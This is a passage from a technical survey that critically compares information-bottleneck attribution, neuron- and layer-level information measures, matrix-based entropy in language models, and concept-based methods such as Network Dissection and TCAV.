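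In medical images, too, the best layer isn't obvious in advance. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) explains networks that diagnose types of leukaemia from many photographs of blood cells. It places the bottleneck at the third convolutional layer because that worked better than the recommended deepest layer. The best attribution method also changed with the dataset and the test, and neither IBA nor InputIBA was consistently the best.

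*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much maps from different layers can differ for a single decision. In one photograph, the map from a vision transformer's second block highlighted a barrel, while the fifth block's map highlighted the top of some wheels and the eighth block's map highlighted the bottom. No layer gave the best map for most images.

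CoIBA adds noise in several layers at once, using the same λ for a given patch in each. In the base-sized transformer ViT-B, these are layers 4 to 12. The optimiser therefore has to find patches that the prediction needs throughout these layers, and users don't have to choose a single layer. On ViT-B, CoIBA improved insertion from IBA's 59.1 percent to 62.6 percent and deletion from 17.2 to 13.0 percent. It beat IBA on both tests for all ten transformers in the main comparison. However, it was not always better at locating objects. On ViT-B, it scored 0.248 on Zhang and colleagues' localisation metric, compared with 0.297 for IBA.

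Hong and colleagues also claim to guarantee that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every layer that receives noise. To simplify the calculation, they penalize only the information that passes the first of these layers, and argue that this amount is at least the average over all of them. That isn't always true. Suppose Z in the first layer carries 0.5 bits about one activation, and the next layer copies it to 100 hidden units, each with its own noise. With λ = 0.5 throughout, the second layer passes 2.8 bits about its own input, some of which is noise from the first layer. Only the guarantee depends on this argument, not the better test scores.

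### Unfamiliar activations

IBA assumes that a network's behaviour on partly noisy activations helps explain its normal behaviour. The noise is meant to keep the activations' usual mean and variance, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of activations and noise generally matches neither. At λ = 0.5, for example, the mixture has half the normal variance if λ doesn't depend on the activation. Independent noise also disrupts the patterns that activations normally form across neighbouring locations and related channels.

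Gaussian noise can produce values that are impossible for the layer. Blocks in ResNet-50 end with a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. If an activation is Gaussian with mean 0 before the ReLU, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the ReLU's output is negative about a quarter of the time.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* how misleading such inputs can be. They optimised masks over pixels to keep a class probability high, then removed the channels that had supported the prediction on the original image. Between 79 and 82 percent of the insertion score remained, so the network was reaching the same answer on the masked images through other channels. The optimisation could produce the target class even from an entirely black image. They did not test IBA in this experiment, but IBA also optimises a mask for a target class. Removing the same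 channels during IBA would show whether its predictions also rely on other channels.

Training a network with the noise already in place would avoid part of the problem. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for vision transformers, with bottlenecks on the information that attention moves between patches. The network can then adapt to the noise, but the results describe a specially trained network rather than an existing one.

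### Matching images with text

Several successors apply the bottleneck to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced this version, called M2IB. The text replaces the target class, so the method doesn't need class labels.

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that the random noise makes maps differ between runs and that the choice of β can change the explanation entirely. They also point out that a KL divergence is never negative, so the maps can't show evidence against a match. In one example, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the text was about a dog.

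Their alternative uses a single λ for the whole layer and shrinks the noise to zero, which makes the result repeatable. They report that it improved image explanations by an average of 9 percent and ran faster. But it no longer measures information in bits. Without noise, any λ above zero lets through an unlimited amount of information in theory, since dividing by λ restores the original activations.

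A bottleneck can also produce an attribution when the input doesn't support the target. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) show in *TIB* that existing methods highlight parts of an image even when its caption describes something else, which they call forced explanations. Their method estimates how reliable each image-caption pair is, then adds more noise to unreliable pairs and gives them less influence on the optimisation. In their example of a complete mismatch, this suppressed the attribution. The same concern applies to IBA with an ordinary classifier, because the optimisation favours evidence for whatever target class is chosen.

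## Information carried by single hidden units and whole layers

Researchers also measure the information in parts of a network, from a single hidden unit to a whole layer. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Liu, Amjad and Geiger (2018) scored single hidden units, then removed them to test whether the scores predicted how much removing the units damaged the network.

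### Reducing an activation to one bit

Liu and colleagues record only whether a hidden unit is on or off, because the exact mutual information is usually infinite. A sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, counts as on above 0.5, and a ReLU unit counts as on above 0. Using more than two levels did not significantly change their results.

Let T be the on/off state and Y the class of the image. Liu and colleagues compute three quantities from a set of validation images:

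- The entropy H(T) needs no class labels. The input determines T, so H(T) is also the information that T carries about the input.
- The mutual information I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y) needs class labels.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity also needs them. For each class, it takes the KL divergence between the distribution of T within that class and the distribution of T over all images, and it keeps the largest value.

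The table gives the three scores, in bits, for four made-up hidden units in a network that reads ten equally common digits.

| The hidden unit is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the images of every digit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| every 7 and nothing else | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 80% of 7s and 10% of other digits | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.38 |

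The last unit is on for 17 percent of all images, which gives an entropy of 0.658 bits. Once the digit is known, 0.494 bits of uncertainty remain on average, so the mutual information is about 0.16 bits. The perfect detector of 7s has much higher selectivity than the unit that splits the digits in half, but less mutual information, because it does not distinguish among the other nine digits.

Recording only whether a unit's activation is above zero discards how large the activation is. A ReLU unit whose activation varies between 1 and 10 is always on, so the entropy of its on/off state is zero even though it may carry a lot of information. The advantage over CID is that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number leaves all three scores unchanged, because it never changes whether the unit's activation is above zero.

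### Redundancy and synergy

The information in a layer is not generally the sum of the scores of its single hidden units. Suppose an input has two independent pixels, each black or white with equal probability. One hidden unit copies the first pixel and another copies the second. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the pixels, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one pixel leaves the label as uncertain as before, so each hidden unit has zero bits of information about it. The two units together determine the label, so they have 1 bit of information about it.

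Duplicate units cause the opposite error. If the label is the colour of the first pixel and both hidden units copy that pixel, each unit carries 1 bit about the label, but the pair also carries only 1 bit.

Partial information decomposition separates these cases. It splits the information that two hidden units have about the label into four parts:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which either unit provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second unit, and S is synergistic information, which only the pair provides. Since I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁ and I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂, the joint information minus the sum of the two units' individual values is S − R. In the XOR case, S is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. For the duplicate units, R is 1 bit and the other parts are zero.

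In general, these three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the method needs a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Williams and Beer, who introduced the decomposition in 2010, compare how much information each hidden unit gives about each value of the label and average the smaller amounts. If the label records both pixels, their definition gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, although one would expect one unique bit from each copying unit. This happens because the definition compares the amounts of information and ignores that the two bits are different.

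Adding up the information that individual hidden units carry about the input can overestimate their joint information but never underestimate it. The input determines the on/off states T₁ and T₂ of two units, so their joint information about it is H(T₁,T₂), which never exceeds H(T₁) + H(T₂). A hundred hidden units with an entropy of 1 bit each may therefore carry anything from 1 to 100 bits about the input.

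### Removing hidden units

Liu and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. They removed hidden units in order of score by replacing each unit's output with its average, and measured accuracy on test images.

When Liu and colleagues ranked all 200 hidden units together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked units did more damage than removing units at random. An earlier study by Morcos and colleagues had found the same pattern and concluded that hidden units with high mutual information harm classification. Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Mutual information was higher in the second layer, so the lowest-ranked units were mostly in the first layer, whose outputs the second layer needs. The second layer also had many redundant units, since removing half of the layer had a negligible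 effect.

Within each layer, removing hidden units with low mutual information or low KL selectivity did less damage than removing units at random, and removing those with high scores on either measure did more. Entropy, the only label-free score of the three, had no clear relationship with importance in the first layer and a slightly negative one in the second. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against comparing any of these scores across layers. Their evidence comes from one small type of network, but the reason for the warning applies more widely. A hidden unit's score doesn't measure how many later units depend on it or whether another unit could replace it.

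Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, rank hidden units by a different entropy, for which lower values are better. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Each channel produces a 14 by 14 map of activations, which the method treats as a table of connections between 14 points, so a strong activation in row 3 and column 7 connects points 3 and 7. The method adds connections from strongest to weakest and records how many it has added when the first hole appears. A hole is a closed loop that triangles of connected points don't fill in.

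This number, the birth point, varies from image to image. For 100 images of one class, Zhao and Zhang divide the share of images that have a birth point by the entropy of the birth point's distribution. The method needs class labels to choose the images, but no annotated concepts.

The score measures how consistent a pattern is, not how much information it carries. A channel that produced the same map, containing a hole, for every image would have zero entropy and an infinite score but carry no information about the input. The birth point can also change when a pattern moves, although Zhao and Zhang describe the underlying structure as unaffected by shifts. For example, activations at (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and (1,4) form a loop through points 1 to 4. Shifted one column to the right, the same activations connect 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 1–5, which makes a filled triangle and no hole.

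The ranking was still strongly related to accuracy. For photographs of hognose snakes, accuracy fell from 58 to 9 percent after Zhao and Zhang removed the 17 highest-ranked channels. When they removed the lowest-ranked channels first, accuracy rose to 92 percent with 96 percent of the channels gone, then collapsed as they removed the last few. The test appears to use only hognose snake photographs, so a network that labeled every image "hognose snake" would score 100 percent, and the rise doesn't mean that the smaller network is better.

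Zhao and Zhang also sort channels into four roles by adding them back in order of rank. Core channels improve accuracy on both training and test images, overfitted ones only on training images, generalising ones only on test images, and confusing ones on neither. Each role applies to one class, and Zhao and Zhang point out that a channel that is confusing for one class may be core for another.

### Do networks compress their inputs as they learn?

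Measuring a layer as a whole avoids having to add up the information in single hidden units. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted how much information each layer carried about the input, which needs no labels, and about the label as training progressed. They used small tanh networks with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and sorted each activation into one of 30 bins between −1 and 1.

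Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. In the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. In the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small sample of the data, and believed that it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. But in networks they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label.

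Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the result depends on the activation function. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) summarises their argument that the compression occurs because tanh saturates, with its output flattening near −1 and 1, and that the same pattern doesn't appear with ReLU. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which lacks the randomness that had been thought to cause it.

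A single hidden unit is enough to show the effect of saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues use an example with four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Here the inputs are equally likely, and the unit multiplies its input by a weight before applying tanh or ReLU. The table shows how many bits each method measures as the weight grows.

| Activation and measurement | Weight 0.1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, exact | 2 | 2 |
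| tanh, 30 bins | 2 | 1 |
| tanh, 3,000 bins | 2 | 2 |
| tanh, Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| ReLU, bins as wide as the 30 above | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At a weight of 3, the inputs 1 and 3 give tanh outputs of 0.995 and almost exactly 1. These outputs are still different, but they fall into the same bin out of 30, so the binned information drops by half. ReLU maps both negative inputs to zero even at small weights, and a larger weight only moves the outputs for the two positive inputs further apart.

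Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binning measures clustering, which is how closely a layer groups its features at the chosen resolution. Clustering is a real property of the network, and they found that features from the same class cluster during training, with or without noise. But they found evidence that compression may not cause good performance on new data.

Researchers can also use noise to measure how much input information a layer carries. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts noise added only for the measurement with noise that is part of the network. If the noise is added only for the measurement, later layers still receive the exact activations and can use distinctions that the measurement misses. Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network, so later layers receive the noisy activations and can't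 use the lost information either. The drawback is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of hidden units in a layer. For one experiment, their theorem required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that the estimates were stable.

Later experiments don't agree on a general pattern. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* found both a fitting phase and a compression phase in a ReLU network trained on MNIST, so ReLU doesn't always prevent measured compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers. The first shift to compression came as the training loss began to fall faster, whereas in Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, compression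 starts only once the training error is small.

Conklin and colleagues saw both phases in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Across 47 open models, they also found that those with less information about individual tokens tended to do better on benchmarks (correlation −0.38), and that the ratio of output to input information predicted performance better (0.52). These correlations don't establish that compression improves a model. The study's soft form of binning also groups states by direction, so a fall in measured information may again reflect clustering.

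### Matrix-based entropy

Much recent work on language models uses a quantity that is easier to compute. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, stack the hidden states of a prompt's tokens as the rows of a matrix Z and calculate the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between tokens. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The matrix-based entropy is

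S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Each share is the fraction of the states' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. The entropy is 1 bit for two tokens whose states are equally long and at right angles, and zero if the states are identical. If the states are at right angles but one is ten times longer, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

Skean and colleagues call this prompt entropy when they apply it to the tokens of one prompt, and dataset entropy when they apply it to the average states of many prompts. Neither needs labels. In Pythia, a family of decoder-only models, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, while in BERT it stayed high throughout. An image transformer that predicts one patch after another showed the same dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to this type of training rather than to language. They interpret the dip as the model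 filtering out unneeded information. On 32 tasks that use hidden states as text embeddings, the best middle layer typically beat the last layer, by 2 to 16 percent on average.

The formula measures how evenly states spread over directions, so it doesn't support that interpretation. If a layer gave the first token the state (1, 0, 0, …), the second (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, whatever the words were, its prompt entropy would be the highest possible, but its states would contain no information about the words. Stretching one direction a thousandfold could also bring the entropy close to zero without losing any information, since shrinking that direction again would restore the original states.

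Skean and colleagues give a theorem stating that the mutual information between input and representation can't exceed H(Z), which they interpret as dataset entropy. But the proof uses Shannon entropy, which the appendix calls only "analogous" to matrix-based entropy, and the bound can fail for matrix-based entropy. If 1,000 prompts had average states equal to 1, 2, …, 1,000 times the same vector, the matrix-based entropy would be zero, but the state would still identify the prompt, which takes about 10 bits.

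Another of their theorems, on effective rank, has its inequality reversed. Effective rank is the exponential of the same kind of entropy, but computed from the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. According to the theorem, effective rank can't exceed exp(S), but singular values of 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.89 and an exp(S) of 1.65.

### The valley in the middle layers

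In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the valley largely to a single token. In the middle layers of many language models, the state of the first token becomes thousands of times longer than in the early layers. They proved that one very long state must make the largest eigenvalue dominate the others, which lowers the entropy. For example, 100 tokens with states of length 1 at right angles to each other have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Making the first state 1,000 times longer reduces the entropy to 0.002 bits, even though the other 99 states haven't changed.

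The first token is usually a beginning-of-text marker. Nothing comes before it, so in a decoder-only model its state is the same for every prompt. A vector with no information about the prompt can therefore produce most of the apparent compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer. The entropy then stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

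This may not explain every valley. *The Router Within* (2026) leaves out the token with the longest state before computing the entropy, yet the entropy still fell from 4.01 to 1.83 across a single block about two-thirds of the way through its 64-layer model. If these values are in nats, the states went from spreading over the equivalent of 55 equally used directions to about 6. A second unusually long state could also cause such a fall, so it would be useful to repeat the measurement with all the states scaled to the same length.

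*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompt entropy, which measures the spread of token states within a single text, was low in the middle layers and rose in the last ones in all eight models it tested. Only the Qwen models had high values in the early layers. The absolute values changed with the texts used, and those in the middle layers were too close to the minimum to compare compression between models. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* reported higher entropy in deeper layers, but it compared states from many texts rather than tokens within one.

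A decoder gives more direct evidence about the input. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear decoder at each layer to identify a token from its own hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the end. The entropy valley therefore coincides with a loss of linearly decodable information about the token. But they found a similar dip in accuracy in a model with full attention, where each token also draws on later ones, even though the model's entropy stayed roughly constant, so matrix-based entropy can't replace the decoder. Neither the entropy valley nor the dip in accuracy shows that the information is gone. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the two closest prompt states were further apart in the middle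 layer than in the first.

The studies also disagree about whether low entropy makes a layer useful. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models and found the best results between 25 and 75 percent of the way through, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Rizwan and colleagues found that embeddings were weak at 40 to 60 percent depth, around the entropy minimum, and usually best in the last few layers. Researchers who use entropy to choose a layer have also drawn opposite conclusions. *The Router Within* selects the layer with the lowest entropy for retrieving skills. That layer came first among six after training, but the comparison reversed without training. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which uses hidden states to speed up text generation, chooses a layer with high entropy. Llama 3.1 8B has high entropy both in its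 first layer and around layer 27, so the paper also requires the chosen layer to be in the second half of the model.

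## Comparison with methods that use human-annotated concepts

A CID map or a layer's entropy gives an amount of information but doesn't identify what the information is about. In Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV, people first define concepts such as "wheel" or "striped" with masks or example photographs, and the method then looks for those concepts in a layer's activations.

### Network Dissection

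*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tests how well single hidden units pick out named concepts. Its dataset, Broden, combines five existing collections of photographs with labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, and adds a colour name for every pixel. Most labels come with a mask that marks the concept's pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole photographs. The paper gives the total as 1,197 concepts, although its counts for the six categories add up to 1,376.

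The method needs a trained convolutional network, in which each hidden unit produces a map of activations over the image:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the map of each hidden unit k.
2. Find the threshold that the hidden unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks and keep the region M_k(x) where the activation reaches the threshold.
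4. For each concept c with mask L_c(x), compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the combined area, with both summed over images:

IoU = Σ|M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ|M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

5. Give the hidden unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a hidden unit marks 300 pixels in a photograph of a bird, the beak's mask covers 200 pixels, and the two share 120. In a second photograph, the unit marks 100 pixels, none of them on the beak, whose mask again covers 200. Across both photographs, the shared area is 120 pixels and the combined area is (300 + 200 − 120) + (100 + 200) = 680 pixels, so the IoU is 120/680 ≈ 0.18. The unit counts as a beak detector even though it missed the beak in one of the two photographs.

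The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the hidden unit's region and the mask are the same size, they need to share only 8 percent of their pixels. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a hidden unit that marked pixels at random would score at most about 0.005. But for large concepts, the cut-off can be impossible to reach. If a colour covers 20 percent of all pixels, a hidden unit that marks 0.5 percent of them can score at most 0.025, even if every pixel it marks has that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

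Human raters also checked the names. They looked at the image patches that most activated each hidden unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The table covers only units for which raters had accepted an earlier human description. The middle column gives the share of those descriptions that a second group of raters also accepted.

| Convolutional layer | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection's names accepted |
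|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

Some disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern. For example, people called one hidden unit in the fourth layer a window detector, while Network Dissection matched it to "chequered".

Bau and colleagues compare layers by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector in each. Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers of AlexNet, and more object and part detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is reassuring because its input contained no colour.

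### Combinations of hidden units

A concept may also be spread over several hidden units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, test this by learning a weight w_k for every hidden unit in a layer. Each hidden unit is either on or off at a given position, using the same 0.5 percent threshold, and the predicted mask is

M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]),

where 1[…] is 1 if the activation A_k(x) exceeds the threshold T_k and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the concept if this number is above ½, which means that the weighted sum is positive.

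One hidden unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Suppose the weights for "sheep" are 2 for this unit, 1 for a unit that responds to wool, and −3 for a unit that responds to manes. A woolly torso then scores 2 + 1 = 3 and counts as a sheep, while a torso with a mane scores 2 − 3 = −1 and does not.

When the task was to mark a concept's pixels, the learned combination matched or beat the best single hidden unit for 76 to 92 percent of concepts, depending on the layer. When the task was to say whether a photograph contained the concept, it did so for 85 to 90 percent. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance at marking pixels peaked with 8 hidden units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the full Net2Vec, a version limited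 to 16 hidden units, and Network Dissection as baselines.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best single hidden unit for a concept had an IoU of zero in many of the photographs that contained it, often because its activation never reached the threshold. A score summed over the whole dataset hides these misses, as in the beak example. The gain from combining hidden units was five to six times in networks trained without class labels and two to four times in the others. Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, perhaps partly because they looked at hidden units one at a time.

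A single hidden unit was often the best choice for several concepts. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 percent of hidden units were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable in that layer because the concepts tested outnumbered its hidden units 10.7 to 1.

The learned weights form a vector for each concept, and Fong and Vedaldi compare these vectors to see which concepts the network represents similarly. The result depends on the task. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the weights were trained to mark pixels, but "muzzle" and "paw" when they were trained to classify whole photographs. A network therefore doesn't have one correct vector for "dog". The weights show that a concept can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it, since the rest of the network may never combine the hidden units in that way.

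### A concept's effect on a prediction

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether a class score depends on a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, from random pictures, using their activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept pictures.

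For a photograph x, the sensitivity of a class to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's feature and h computes the class's raw score from it. S(x) is the rate at which the score rises when the feature moves a tiny distance towards "striped". If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S(x) is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive, so if this is true of 80 out of 100 zebras, the score is 0.8.

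The score ignores the size of the effect. A concept that raised the zebra score by a negligible amount in every photograph would get the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues point out that a different measure could include the size.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite its high score.

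TCAV also showed that the class "apron" was sensitive to the concept "female", although the network was never given gender labels. In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, a type of aneurysm typical of more severe cases had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. This suggested a plausible reason why the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

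A concept vector represents whatever separates the example pictures from the random ones, which may not be the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits and ties.

### The case against annotation

Cheng and colleagues avoid annotated concepts because there is no standard list of visual concepts, so any list may be biased, and because labelling every concept would cost too much. They use the term "dark matter" for patterns that a network uses but that have no explicit name. Zhang and colleagues add that annotators' subjective judgements could make an analysis less trustworthy.

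In Network Dissection's human test, raters accepted 82 percent of the human descriptions for the first layer but only 37 percent of the names from the Broden dataset. People could describe most of these patterns, but Broden often had no suitable word. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the dataset, however clear the concept is to a person.

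Broden covers its concepts unevenly, with an average of 59,250 sample images per colour but only 38 per scene. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi found 133 concepts for which their combination of hidden units classified photographs less accurately than a single unit, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. A low score can therefore mean that the dataset has too few examples rather than that the network lacks the concept. Broden also does not label distinctions such as left and right, so a hidden unit that responds only to left legs can at best be labelled "leg", with a reduced score.

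Whether annotation takes too much work depends on the research question. Cheng and colleagues wanted to count everything that a layer might encode, which would be impossible to label. But testing one suspected concept can take few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell".

Label-free scores also depend on human choices, including the tolerance, the size of the grid cells, the threshold for a knowledge point, and the decision to make the noise on different pixels independent. These choices can bias a result as much as a list of concepts can, and their bias may be harder to notice than gaps in a list, which a reader can check.

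### Amounts without names

The main argument for annotated concepts is that a discarding score measures where and how much a network uses its input, but not which features it detects there. For example, the sum layer outputs a photograph's total brightness. If we change its weights from 1 to −1 in every second column of pixels, it detects stripes instead, with an output of zero for an evenly grey wall and a large value for narrow vertical stripes. But every pixel still has the same gradient norm, so the two layers have identical CID maps for every photograph.

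A CID map doesn't name the concept a network uses, but the location it highlights sometimes helps a person guess the concept. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays partly by recognising a hospital's watermark in one corner. A CID map might show that the corner matters, and anyone who looks at the X-ray would see the watermark. If the network instead relies on a faint grain that the hospital's scanner leaves across the whole image, location doesn't help identify it. TCAV could test for either one, but only after someone had suspected it and collected examples.

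Adding annotated masks to a CID map would show which parts of an object the knowledge points lie on, but not which visual features the network uses there. A researcher could report that 60 percent of a bird's knowledge points lie on its wings without knowing whether the network uses the wings' colour, outline or pattern.

Papers on label-free measures also use the word "concept" in ways that can make their results sound more specific than they are. In the 2019 version of CID, Ma and colleagues use "visual concept" to mean one particular input. Their "visual concepts" and those of Cheng and colleagues lack the names and fixed meanings that concepts have in Network Dissection.

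### Rotation and rescaling

The two families are also affected differently by changes to a layer that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new hidden unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, although the rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it.

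CID doesn't change in this test, because rotation preserves the distances between features. But rescaling a single hidden unit changes CID, even if the next layer compensates. Rescaling doesn't affect Network Dissection, because its threshold changes with the activations. It doesn't affect Net2Vec's method of marking pixels either.

TCAV behaves more like CID. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, the gradient of the class score is (1, −1), and the boundary for "striped" is at right angles to (1, 2). The sensitivity is negative, since 1 − 2 = −1. Scaling (1, 2) to length 1 doesn't affect the sign. Suppose we now double the second hidden unit's activations and halve its outgoing weights. The gradient becomes (1, −0.5), and the same boundary is at right angles to (1, 1), so the sensitivity is positive, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If this happened for every photograph, the TCAV score would rise from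 0 to 1 although the network still computed the same function.

| Change that preserves the outputs | CID | Network Dissection | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the activations | same | changes | same, if the classifier finds the same boundary |
| Rescaling single hidden units | changes | same | can change |

Network Dissection's count of detectors therefore describes how a layer arranges its information over hidden units, not how much information it holds. Training choices can affect this arrangement much more than accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, clearly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although accuracy was 50.5 percent with it and 50.0 percent without. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations while it learns.

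### One bird classifier

A network might recognise downy woodpeckers by the white bars on their wings, but also rely on a red feeder because most of its training photographs of the species came from one garden. The table compares what the methods could contribute in this example.

| | CID | Network Dissection and Net2Vec | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs required | The network and one photograph | The network and many photographs with labels or masks | The network, examples of the concept, random pictures and photographs of woodpeckers |
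| Question answered | Which pixels can change without moving the feature far? | Which hidden units, alone or together, match a named concept? | Does moving the feature towards "barred" raise the woodpecker score? |
| Comparison across layers | Adjusts for a layer's overall sensitivity but not for the scale of single hidden units | Uses the same concepts throughout, but they suit some layers better, and wider layers have more chances of a match | Uses the same 0-to-1 scale, but needs a new vector for every layer |
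| Causal support | Changes pixels and measures the effect on the feature, not on the prediction | None, since a match doesn't show that the network uses the concept | Measures the effect of a tiny change in the feature, which may match no real photograph |
| Typical failure | Marks the wing without separating bars from colour | Misses the feeder if it isn't on the list | Picks up something else that the examples share, such as tree bark |

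The methods would work best in sequence. A CID map could draw attention to the feeder, which few people would think to list as a bird concept. TCAV could then test "red feeder" and "barred" separately. Painting the feeder out of the photographs and checking the woodpecker score would be more direct than either method.

The papers that introduced the label-free measures do little to test them in combination with methods that use human-annotated concepts. Cheng and colleagues discuss Network Dissection and TCAV as alternatives but run neither, and Guan and colleagues cite Network Dissection but do not run it.

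Kim and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, although they compare TCAV with attribution maps, not with discarding scores. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions were always correct for one network and wrong at varying rates for the others. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured accuracy. TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed these results.

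Fifty people then looked at attribution maps for two of the networks and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Attribution maps can therefore mislead people even when the image and the caption are in different places.

However, the test favors TCAV over the maps. The researchers gave TCAV the two concepts in advance and read its scores, while people had to judge the maps by eye. Adding up the attribution inside and outside the caption would have been fairer. The same could be done with CID, and because the correct answer is known for these networks, they would be good for testing both families of methods together.

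### Labels in the label-free studies

CID and RU don't need annotated concepts, but many of the conclusions drawn from them rely on other human labels.

| Analysis | Human input |
|---|---|
| CID or RU map of one photograph | None |
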